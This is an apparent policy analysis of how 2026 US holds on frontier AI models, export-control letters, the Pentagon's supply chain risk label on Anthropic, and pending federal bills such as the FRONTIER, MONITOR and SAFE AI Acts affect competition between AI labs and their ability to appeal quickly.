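Tom Chavez, who starts and invests in AI companies, built businesses under strict European and American privacy laws. He explains in *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (Chavez, 2026) that entrepreneurs could read those laws, design products to meet them and even found companies that helped others comply. They can't do this with a rule they haven't read. He argues that secrecy favours established firms because start-ups have no government-relations departments to find out the rules for them. Chavez and Rothrock both wrote in support of the lawsuit and run businesses that depend on access to frontier models, so they aren't disinterested. But their argument doesn't need much evidence, since the White House itself briefed selected companies and left the rest to guess.

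Compliance costs add to the disadvantage because many of them don't shrink with the size of the lab. A lab has to prepare documents, negotiate confidentiality and intellectual property terms, and assign engineers to answer the testers' questions. If this costs $2m per model, it takes 0.01 per cent of annual revenue at a lab earning $20bn and 5 per cent at a lab earning $40m. The small lab may also have no older model good enough to sell while it waits.

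A test based on capability should exempt most small labs, since few of them build models that are unusually good at hacking. But only participants learn whether a model is covered, so a small lab must either take part or release its model and risk a recall. Publishing the procedure would remove some of this burden, and a free preliminary test with an answer within a few days would remove most of the rest.

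The burden also falls on the labs' customers. Rothrock has considered moving part of his small engineering team from product development to work on fallbacks, including models that would run on Legion's own hardware. He can't tell whether that would be prudent or wasteful, because he doesn't know what leads the government to suspend a model. A large company can pay for fallbacks without slowing its other work.

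### Fairer terms for a preview

The easiest remedy is to publish eligibility criteria. These might require an applicant to maintain software or run services that many people depend on, to keep its access secure, and to report and repair the flaws it finds. Governments should also specify whether foreign organisations and staff qualify. This matters to Legion, whose developers other than Rothrock are based in Canada, and to allied governments, whose eligibility was still unclear in August. Legion would probably not qualify, since a legal drafting tool is not critical infrastructure. But Rothrock would know why, and he could expect officials to turn down a rival drafting company too.

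Open applications would let in defenders who aren't customers of any lab, but vetting takes time. If officials needed three weeks to check an applicant, a preview as short as GPT-5.6's would be over before they answered. They could vet organisations in advance and keep a register that every lab would use for its previews. This would also stop officials from giving one lab a long list of partners and its rival a short one. Members would have to renew their places, or the register would come to favour the companies that joined first.

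Limits on commercial use address competition between customers more directly. Partners could use the model to find and repair flaws, but could not build it into products or sell services based on it until everyone had access. Labs would also have less reason to propose their biggest customers as partners.

Enforcement would be imperfect because a lab can see how much a partner uses a model on the lab's servers, but not always why. A bank that asks the model to rewrite code might be fixing a security flaw or building a trading tool. Engineers also cannot forget what they have learned about a model's abilities. A ban on launching products is easier to police than a ban on preparing them, because launches are public. But partners could still prepare products, so a launch ban would remove only part of their advantage.

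Equal terms would matter most for partners that compete with the lab. If one rival developer may test a held model, others that meet the same security conditions should be able to as well. Each would have to keep its testers apart from the staff who set prices and launch dates, a separation familiar from government contracting. Each would also have to send its findings to the developer and to officials at the same time. Cloud companies should also be able to distribute the preview on equal terms, so that approved partners don't have to move their work to one particular platform. A lab might reasonably object to letting rivals examine its unreleased product, and it should be free to keep them all out, provided that it makes no exception for its own investors.

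Executive Order 14409 sets no time limit on the partner stage, yet the benefit of a preview shrinks as it goes on. Suppose a new model could uncover 800 serious flaws in its partners' software, and partners find half of the remaining flaws each week. They would find 400 in the first week, 200 in the second, 100 in the third and 50 in the fourth. Customers without access would lose about as much in the fourth week as in the first, and perhaps more as the partners' lead grew.

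In this example, a two-week search finds 600 of the 800 flaws. The partners would then need time to repair the last ones they found, so a limit of about three weeks might be sensible. Officials who wanted longer should have to state publicly how many serious flaws remained unrepaired and give more defenders access for the extra days.

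## How can a lab challenge a decision in time?

A lab that disagrees with a hold needs an answer within days, because its model may lead the market for only a few months. When the Commerce Department's letter arrived on June 12, 2026, Anthropic chose to negotiate, and Fable 5 returned after 19 days. Applying for an export licence could have taken longer, since Commerce's rules give officials up to 90 days to decide. Anthropic could also have appealed to one of the department's under secretaries, but the order would have stayed in force unless the under secretary agreed to suspend it, and it had come from the secretary himself. Anthropic could have sued with a respectable argument, but it would have had little chance of winning quickly.

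### The legal basis of the June 12 letter

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often sent these letters to chip makers selling to China. It keeps them private, and broader public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

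Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation fits the letter badly, because the letter required a licence for every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons.

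A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under Commerce's regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable 5 user receives neither, because the user gets only replies to prompts and never sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture or code. Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown adds that, under three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software is not an export. All three are still on the department's website.

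The government could reply that access amounts to release, because a foreign lab with access can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay points to a precedent against that argument. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

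Law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He calls its legal framework "facially plausible" because the regulations define technology broadly enough that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might qualify. But he doubts that merely using a model remotely is an export, and thinks a ban on all foreign access would need evidence that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Commerce's letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, so his best argument for the government supports a narrower order.

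Commerce could have acted more neutrally under the same law. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish a control in a category for newly identified technologies, with technical thresholds that every developer could read. The control would have applied to any lab whose model crossed the thresholds.

### Why a judge could do little about it

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed an agency's powers. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from that review. The previous export law gave the Commerce Department a similar exemption, which was unusual even among export control statutes, according to a 1991 paper from the National Academies Press.

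A company can still argue that an agency acted entirely outside its powers, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim. Such claims rarely succeed, as Katsas (2022) explained for the D.C. Circuit in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, repeating an earlier description of them as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The Commerce Department had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over forced labour, which the company said the law didn't allow. The court required the company to show that Commerce had broken a "clear and mandatory" limit set by Congress, not just that it had misread the law. Judges defer further when national security is involved.

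That ruling weakens the best arguments against the June letter. The Harvard essay relies heavily on Commerce's own regulations, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency exceeds its powers merely by breaking its own rules. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House passed in January to extend export controls to remote use. They reason that Congress would not need the bill if Commerce already had that power, but the textile company's similar argument from a pending bill failed.

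A challenger could still argue that, under the statute, answering a prompt is not an export. That argument is stronger than the textile company's because it concerns the limits of the whole export system. Even so, the judge would have to find the error extreme, which would probably take weeks.

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that lost access to Fable 5, sued on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control law. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Courts normally dismiss a request to cancel an order that no longer exists, unless the dispute is of a kind that ends too quickly to litigate and is likely to recur. A 19-day hold might qualify for this exception, but a ruling a year later would come too late for the lab that was held and could only help labs in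 future disputes.

### The constitutional argument

Despite the exemption, a lab can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the First Amendment, which protects free speech, might limit an AI licensing scheme. When a government requires a licence for speech, it must normally set clear standards, decide promptly, allow court review and carry the burden of justifying a refusal.

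Several of these requirements come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a censorship board, and an exhibitor who disagreed with the board had to sue. The Court ruled that the board must either license a film within a short, fixed period or go to court itself. In 1971 the Court set specific time limits for cases in which customs officers seized imported material as obscene. The government had 14 days to start court proceedings, which then had to finish within 60 days.

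The June letter would do badly on every point. It set no date for a decision and no standard that Anthropic could meet to get the model back. The law allowed almost no review, and Anthropic had to persuade officials that Fable 5 was safe.

It is less clear that the First Amendment applies. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the export licensing of his encryption program and won in two courts, but Mark and Scher note that his case doesn't bind other courts. They expect judges to protect text that people produce with a model, and probably the algorithms that engineers write, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. The First Amendment's strict safeguards also don't apply to rules that ignore a work's message and regulate only how and when people distribute it. Courts have repeatedly upheld limits on software that are based on what the software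 does.

A judge could therefore treat a hold as a rule about hacking tools and let it stand. Mark and Scher still advise lawmakers to assume strong protection and build in the safeguards from the start. This is also good for competition, because a lab whose model is held without a standard or a deadline can't tell whether officials are treating it like its rivals.

### What a losing bidder can do

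Companies that lose bids for defence contracts have a faster and better-defined remedy. They can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, so the agency that awarded the contract doesn't judge its own decision. The GAO must decide within 100 days. It only makes recommendations, but agencies almost always follow them.

The agency must freeze the contract if the protest arrives within ten days of the award, or within five days of the agency's required explanation of its choice. Without a freeze, the winner could spend 100 days building the system, and the agency would be reluctant to start again. The agency can override the freeze if it states in writing that urgent circumstances, or in some cases the country's best interests, require work to continue. The protester can challenge the override in court.

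The GAO received about 1,700 cases in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It upheld about 14 per cent of the protests it decided on their merits, but about half of protesters got some relief, because agencies often correct a mistake before the GAO rules. Protests also haven't overwhelmed the Pentagon. A 2018 RAND Corporation study found that companies protested fewer than 0.3 per cent of defence contracts.

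Companies that lose a government contract can object usefully because they learn why they lost. An agency must explain its decision on request, and for the largest defence contracts the loser gets a redacted copy of the document recording the choice. During a protest, the loser's outside lawyers can read the winner's confidential bid under an order that forbids them to share it with their client. The same method would suit a secret AI benchmark, because lawyers with security clearances could compare their client's results with a rival's without the lab seeing the questions.

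Conflict-of-interest rules limit who may influence the choice of contractor. A company that writes the specification for a contract generally can't bid for it, and a contractor shouldn't evaluate its own products or a competitor's without safeguards. Under similar rules for AI, Amazon could have reported the Fable 5 bypass but not helped officials decide how serious it was. Excluding labs from writing testing standards would be harder, because they have nearly all the expertise. Officials could at least publish each lab's suggestions and let the others respond.

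Another procurement law comes closer to a model review. Some military products must pass a test before the Pentagon will consider buying them, and established suppliers could use such tests to keep newcomers out. Section 3243 of Title 10 therefore requires an agency to:

- justify the test in writing before imposing it
- give any potential supplier the full requirements on request, and keep them no stricter than necessary
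- estimate what the testing will cost the supplier
- offer a prompt chance to take the test
- tell a supplier promptly whether it passed and, if it failed, exactly why

If the agency pays a contractor to run the test, the contractor must not stand to gain from keeping new suppliers out. The law covers only purchases, so it didn't apply to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Congress could copy most of it into a law on AI testing, and the main change would be an exception for secret test questions.

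### The JEDI contract

Procurement's protections work slowly when the dispute is about political interference. In 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a single-winner cloud computing contract worth up to $10bn over ten years. Many observers expected Amazon to win. In July 2019 President Trump, who had often attacked Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, said publicly that he was looking into complaints about the contract. The Pentagon chose Microsoft that October.

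Amazon went to the Court of Federal Claims instead of the GAO. It argued that the Pentagon had misjudged the bids and that Trump had pushed officials to reject Amazon. In February 2020, less than three months after Amazon sued, the judge stopped work on the contract. She found that the Pentagon had probably misjudged the data storage Microsoft offered in one pricing scenario. Amazon had to put up $42m to cover losses if the injunction proved wrong.

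The claim about Trump took much longer. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in April 2020 that the White House had not pressured the staff who chose Microsoft. But the office could not settle the wider question of White House interference, because officials declined to answer some questions about their communications with the White House. The Pentagon reviewed the bids again and confirmed Microsoft in September 2020. In April 2021 the judge refused to dismiss Amazon's claim of interference, which raised the prospect of years of litigation. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, saying that it no longer met the department's needs.

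In December 2022 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on a replacement contract, under which they compete for orders worth up to $9bn in total. The protest eventually helped competition, because four suppliers now share work that would have gone to one. But the Pentagon waited more than three years for its cloud service, and no court ruled on the claim of interference. An AI lab that suspects favouritism should therefore not base its appeal on proving officials' motives. Showing that officials applied a different test to a rival's model is quicker, provided the lab's lawyers can see the records.

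### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A government can also hurt a lab through its purchasing, without holding back any model. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200m, and its contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

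On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The next day, according to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems.

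Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin gave it a preliminary win on March 26 and a nearly complete one on August 27. Her final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government conceded that Claude posed no more risk than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin noted that days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude as essential to national security. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier, but not that it may order everyone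 else to boycott one.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on April 8 declined to suspend the label during the lawsuit. That law normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it, but Hegseth used an exception for urgent cases. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military technology in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

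On September 25 the judges upheld Anthropic's supply chain risk label by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, Judge Katsas, who also wrote the 2022 textile ruling, found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

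Both courts examined much the same events, but the D.C. Circuit asked whether a fear was reasonable, while Lin looked for evidence behind it and found none. They also considered somewhat different dangers. Lin established that Anthropic can't access a copy of Claude once the Pentagon is running it, but a company could in principle train a future version to refuse military work. Any supplier could do this, so the risk doesn't explain why only Anthropic got the label.

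On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will take the case because it has reversed similar panel rulings three times since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

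Officials who can choose between several laws will tend to choose the one that is hardest to challenge. If Congress gives labs a good way to appeal one kind of hold but leaves export controls as they are, officials can use export controls instead. The Center for American Progress therefore wants courts to be able to review any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used".

### What happens to the model during an appeal?

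Freezing a procurement contract usually leaves things as they were before the award, but no interim arrangement for an AI model is equally neutral. If the model stays off the market during the appeal, the lab loses sales even if it wins, and if the model stays on the market, attackers may use it before the judges decide.

| Route | Time to a decision | Position in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's negotiations over Fable 5 | 19 days | Model off sale |
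| First ruling in the California supply chain case | 17 days | Label in force |
| D.C. Circuit's ruling on suspending the label | 28 days from Anthropic's request | Label in force |
| D.C. Circuit's final ruling | 200 days | Label in force |
| Export licence application | Up to 90 days | Export barred |
| GAO protest | Up to 100 days | Contract frozen unless the agency overrides |

Even the fastest of these rulings would have saved Anthropic only two days in June.

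A judge choosing an interim position is comparing two possible mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that officials are right about the danger, *H* the public harm from each day a dangerous model stays on sale, and *L* the loss from each day a safe one is off sale. Keeping the model off the market is better when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *L*.

Suppose *L*, the loss from a day's delay, is $10m. If a dangerous model would do $90m of harm a day (*H*), the judge should keep it off sale whenever officials have more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. If it would do $10m of harm, the chance must be more than 50 per cent. Some of the lab's loss is a rival's gain, so society loses less than the lab does. But the calculation leaves out the damage to competition if officials learn that they can hold a model on thin evidence. Nobody can measure *H* precisely, but officials should at least have to say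 what attackers could do with the model that they couldn't do without it.

Since either choice can be harmful, the best remedy is to shorten the time in which the judge has to guess. Congress could let officials impose a hold immediately but make it expire after seven days unless a judge extends it. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can already approve an emergency wiretap of a suspected spy without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. *Freedman* also supports this approach, because it required the censor, rather than the cinema owner, to go to court.

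Under a seven-day rule, the hold on Fable 5 would have expired on June 19. To extend it, officials would have had to answer Anthropic's claim that weaker models found the same software flaws. If their answer had not satisfied the judge, Fable 5 would have returned 12 days sooner. At the earlier estimate of $6m to $17m a day, that would have been worth roughly $70m to $200m to Anthropic. If officials had shown a serious danger, the judge could have extended the hold until Anthropic finished its new classifier.

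An expiring hold protects a lab only if judges are willing to let it expire. The D.C. Circuit's order in April suggests that many judges would renew a hold whenever officials cited national security, since they would see one company's lost sales as the lesser harm. The surveillance court has approved the great majority of applications, but it usually hears only the government, and in a challenge to a hold the lab would also argue its side. Congress could also require more evidence the longer a hold lasts. A written explanation might be enough for the first week, test results for the second, and a comparison with models already on sale for anything longer. A hold on an unreleased open-weight model should continue until the judge rules.

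Ordinary judges would struggle to assess a disputed benchmark in a week. A small panel of federal judges with security clearances could hear all such cases, with technical advisers to explain the tests. The surveillance court can already appoint outside experts in communications technology. One panel would also see every lab's cases, so it could notice if officials asked more of one lab than of another. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that OpenAI, Google, Amazon and others should go through the same process as Anthropic. Like the testing centre's staff, many advisers would come from the labs, so the panel would need several in case some had conflicts of interest.

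Compensation could cover the losses that a quick ruling doesn't prevent. If the judge finds that officials had no reasonable basis for a hold, the government would pay the lab for the days its model was off sale. The amount would be hard to prove, since a rough estimate of Anthropic's direct loss in June runs from $110m to $320m. A fixed daily rate based on the lab's recent revenue would avoid most disputes over the amount. But money doesn't bring back customers who moved to a rival. It may also do little to discipline officials, because a central Treasury fund, rather than the agency that made the mistake, pays most court judgments against the government. Compensation should therefore be added to a quick ruling, and only for unreasonable holds, so that officials don't hesitate when the evidence is serious but uncertain.

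### Should rivals be able to appeal an approval?

Losing bidders can challenge a rival's contract because the award takes the work away from them, but when officials clear an AI model, a rival lab loses only the advantage of less competition.

Drug regulation shows what can happen when competitors have the power to delay. If a brand-name company sues a generic rival over a patent within 45 days of learning of the rival's application, the FDA generally can't give the generic final approval for 30 months unless the case ends sooner. Some brand-name companies registered additional patents and sued again to get more delays, until Congress limited them in 2003 to one delay for most applications. A lab whose rival was about to launch a better model would have the same reason to sue, and in AI a 30-day delay would be enough to make it worthwhile.

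Rivals have useful knowledge, and reviewers can mistakenly clear a dangerous model. A rival should be able to send officials evidence that a cleared model is dangerous, under the same disclosure rules as any other report, but its complaint should not suspend the clearance. Officials would have to test the claim and reply within a fixed time. If they ignored strong evidence, an independent official who gains nothing from a delay, such as an inspector general, could take the matter to the judges.

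A lab should, however, be able to use a rival's approval in its own appeal. If officials hold its model for behaviour they accepted in a competitor's, the lab could ask the judges to order the same test and restrictions for both. In June, Anthropic could have asked for a test of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI would have had good reason to want an accurate result.

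## How would the 2026 proposals treat competing labs?

Published thresholds, review deadlines and quick appeals would be most secure in a federal law, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. In August, senators told the administration that a "rigorous, predictable, and competitiveness-enhancing" review process needed a statute (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Members of Congress have proposed three substantial bills, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft.

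### What each proposal would do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must report on its models and safety incidents. A developer with more than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an annual auditor. A developer above $5bn in revenue and $10bn in spending must retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the Commerce Department licenses.

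The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. A catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn in property damage, from a single incident. Provisional orders would last about 45 days and final ones up to 90, and the Secretary could renew them. According to the policy-tracking site PolicyRisk, breaking an order could cost a lab up to $10m per violation per day.

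Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The new version leaves stronger state laws in force, whereas the July text would have overridden parts of them. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the assessments.

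The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside the labs to test models before any deployment, even internal. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promise emergency powers for a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

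Politico published Anthropic's draft on October 16, and the company confirmed it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Under the draft, only a federal court could stop a model, at the Commerce Department's request. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and government power to block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

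The table below is based on the July text of the FRONTIER Act and published summaries of the other proposals. "Not specified" means that those sources contain no rule on that point.

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties by revenue and spending | Release of an advanced model; threshold not specified | Internal or external deployment; threshold not specified | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage | A much stronger model; threshold not specified |
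| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge | Government, for risky training; not specified for the wait |
| Deadline | Orders last 45 days, then up to 90, renewable | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Evidence required | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Independent assessment; standard not specified | Government tests against federal standards | Detailed case from Commerce | Risk assessments and outside tests; none specified for the wait |
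| Court review | Fast hearing, with the burden on the government | Not specified | "Due process"; details not specified | Judge decides before any block | Not specified |
| Comparable models already on sale | Orders can reach them; equal treatment not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Court orders can reach them; equal treatment not specified | Not specified |
| Small and open-weight developers | Lighter duties for small ones; releasing weights may require a new risk assessment | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

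None of these sources describes a duty to test a rival's model when officials restrict a comparable one, so all five proposals would allow another selective recall like the one in June.

### An approval duty

Under MONITOR, a lab could not sell a model until the regulator agreed. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

If such a law had applied in June, and each review had taken 30 days from the date the lab was ready to launch, Fable 5 would have gone on sale on July 9 and GPT-5.6 on July 26. Anthropic would have kept its full 17-day lead instead of 11 days, but customers would have got Fable 5 eight days later than it actually returned and GPT-5.6 17 days later than it actually launched. With 14-day reviews, the dates would have been June 23 and July 10, which is better for Anthropic than what happened and only one day later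 for OpenAI.

Requiring approval doesn't guarantee reviews of equal length. If Anthropic's review had taken 18 days longer than OpenAI's, OpenAI would have launched first. MONITOR would need the same review deadline for every application to prevent this.

Approval probably wouldn't have prevented the dispute over the bypass either, since Anthropic says officials had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards. The regulator would have had to decide whether to withdraw an approval it had just given. The rules for withdrawing approval therefore matter to competition as much as the rules for granting it.

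MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act also rely on private verifiers, so evidence could again be uneven across labs. Under the July FRONTIER text, each organisation applying for a verifier's licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the department decides whether they are adequate. Two labs with equally risky models could hire verifiers that use different tests and reach different conclusions.

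Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backs the bill, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because fixed rules can't keep up with the technology, according to a comment in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Competition could improve the tests, but it could also reward the least rigorous verifier, since the lab chooses whom to hire. To guard against this, the July bill requires the department to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the lab ignored its advice. That gives verifiers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make their tests comparable. Requiring every verifier to run a core test in the same way would allow comparison.

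SAFE AI avoids the problem by using government evaluators for every lab. Khan's commentary on OpenAI's earlier proposal, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, supports that choice. With roughly five frontier labs to cover, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private evaluation industry built from scratch. But the government would need to hire enough people, which it has so far failed to do.

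### A court order

Under Anthropic's draft, a model stays on sale unless and until Commerce persuades a judge that it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk on the scale shown in the table. The risk must also come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model.

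Under such a rule, officials could not have sent Anthropic the export control letter on June 12. They would have had to show a court how Amazon's bypass could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage. The known evidence was Amazon's report, and Anthropic says weaker models reproduced its findings. Commerce would probably have lost, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale.

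GPT-5.6 is a less certain case. The White House delayed it with a request, and a ban on suspending models doesn't clearly forbid such requests. But OpenAI would have had much less to fear from refusing, because officials could not have threatened a recall without a judge's approval.

Although the draft applies the same demanding standard to every lab, one clause could favour large ones. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge must consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. This would make it harder to stop a model with 10 million users than an equally dangerous one with 10,000. The clause would also protect a model that has been on sale for six months better than a new one.

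The July FRONTIER text has a similar weakness. A verifier must judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A lab with many customers can point to larger benefits, so the verifier could accept a risk in its model that they would reject in a start-up's. Officials could avoid this by comparing benefits per user, or by assessing only what the model can do.

Safety advocates objected that the draft would make it too hard to block a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that it directs the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. The judge also need not defer to Commerce or to the evaluators who tested the model. Hashim concludes that the draft arguably makes a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. That seems right, although current law is easy to use partly because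 it lets officials act without giving reasons.

FRONTIER's emergency orders fall between the June letter and Anthropic's draft. The Secretary could issue an order before a hearing, but the government would then bear the burden of proof at a fast hearing and would have to cancel the order once the danger had passed. In the July version, these orders are the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. Officials couldn't use export controls for the same reason, though they might still try to justify them on other grounds.

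Under that bill, Lutnick could have taken Fable 5 off sale on June 12, but only with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would have counted as a defence. The bill covers help with a cyberweapon that is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could have argued that anyone could buy the same help from OpenAI. But another clause matches the exclusion in California's and New York's laws, which suggests that a rival selling the same help would not be a defence. Congress should clarify whether officials may hold back one lab's model for something another lab already sells.

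Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how fast models lose share on OpenRouter implies that a model held for 45 days under a provisional order would return with roughly a third less share than it would otherwise have had. A lab that won its hearing in the second week would avoid most of that loss, so the speed of the hearing matters more to it than the limit on the order's length.

### A uniform waiting period

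A waiting period that applies to every lab requires no judgement about any particular model, so officials can't use it to favour one lab. Amodei's version would delay a lab's use of a much stronger model in its own research, but not sales of the model, so Anthropic and OpenAI could both have launched in June on the dates they planned.

A government could apply the same idea to sales. The next table shows what would have happened in June under each rule if reviewers had treated both labs alike.

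| Rule | Fable 5 on sale | GPT-5.6 on sale | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | June 9 to 12, then from July 1 | July 9 | 11 days |
| Approval after 14 days | June 23 | July 10 | 17 days |
| Approval after 30 days | July 9 | July 26 | 17 days |
| Anthropic's draft, if the judge refused to block Fable 5 | June 9 | June 26 | 17 days |
| Amodei's wait, on research use only | June 9 | June 26 | 17 days |
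| 60-day wait before sale | August 8 | August 25 | 17 days |

Any rule that treats the two labs equally preserves Anthropic's 17-day lead. The rules differ in how much they help suppliers they don't cover. Under a 60-day wait before sale, neither of the two models that ranked above Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have been on sale when it launched on July 16. Kimi K3 would have been the top-ranked model on general sale for 23 days, although a shortage of computing power would have limited its sales.

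Whether a wait on research use delays the leader more than its followers depends on how the law defines "much stronger". Suppose Lab A finishes a new model on day 0 and Lab B finishes an equally strong one on day 40. Each lab would need 120 days of research with its older tools to build its next model, but the new model doubles its research speed. Without a wait, Lab A completes its next model on day 60 and Lab B on day 100.

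With a 60-day wait for both, A works at the old pace for 60 days and does the remaining half of the job in 30. It finishes on day 90 and B on day 130. A is still 40 days ahead because the wait delays both labs equally.

But if "much stronger" means stronger than any other model in existence, B's model doesn't qualify, because A's is just as good. Only A waits, so B still finishes on day 100 and A's lead shrinks from 40 days to 10. With a 90-day wait, A finishes on day 105, so a rule that looks uniform puts B ahead by five days. Comparing each model with the same lab's previous one would avoid this, although a lab could then escape the wait by improving in many small steps.

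A could also lose its lead if it were free to sell its new model but not to use it in its own research, because B could buy access and start using it immediately. To prevent this, the wait would have to cover every lab's use of the model to build frontier AI, and outsiders can't easily see what a lab's engineers are doing. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside labs would help with enforcement, but neither the wait nor the evaluators would apply to a lab in Beijing.

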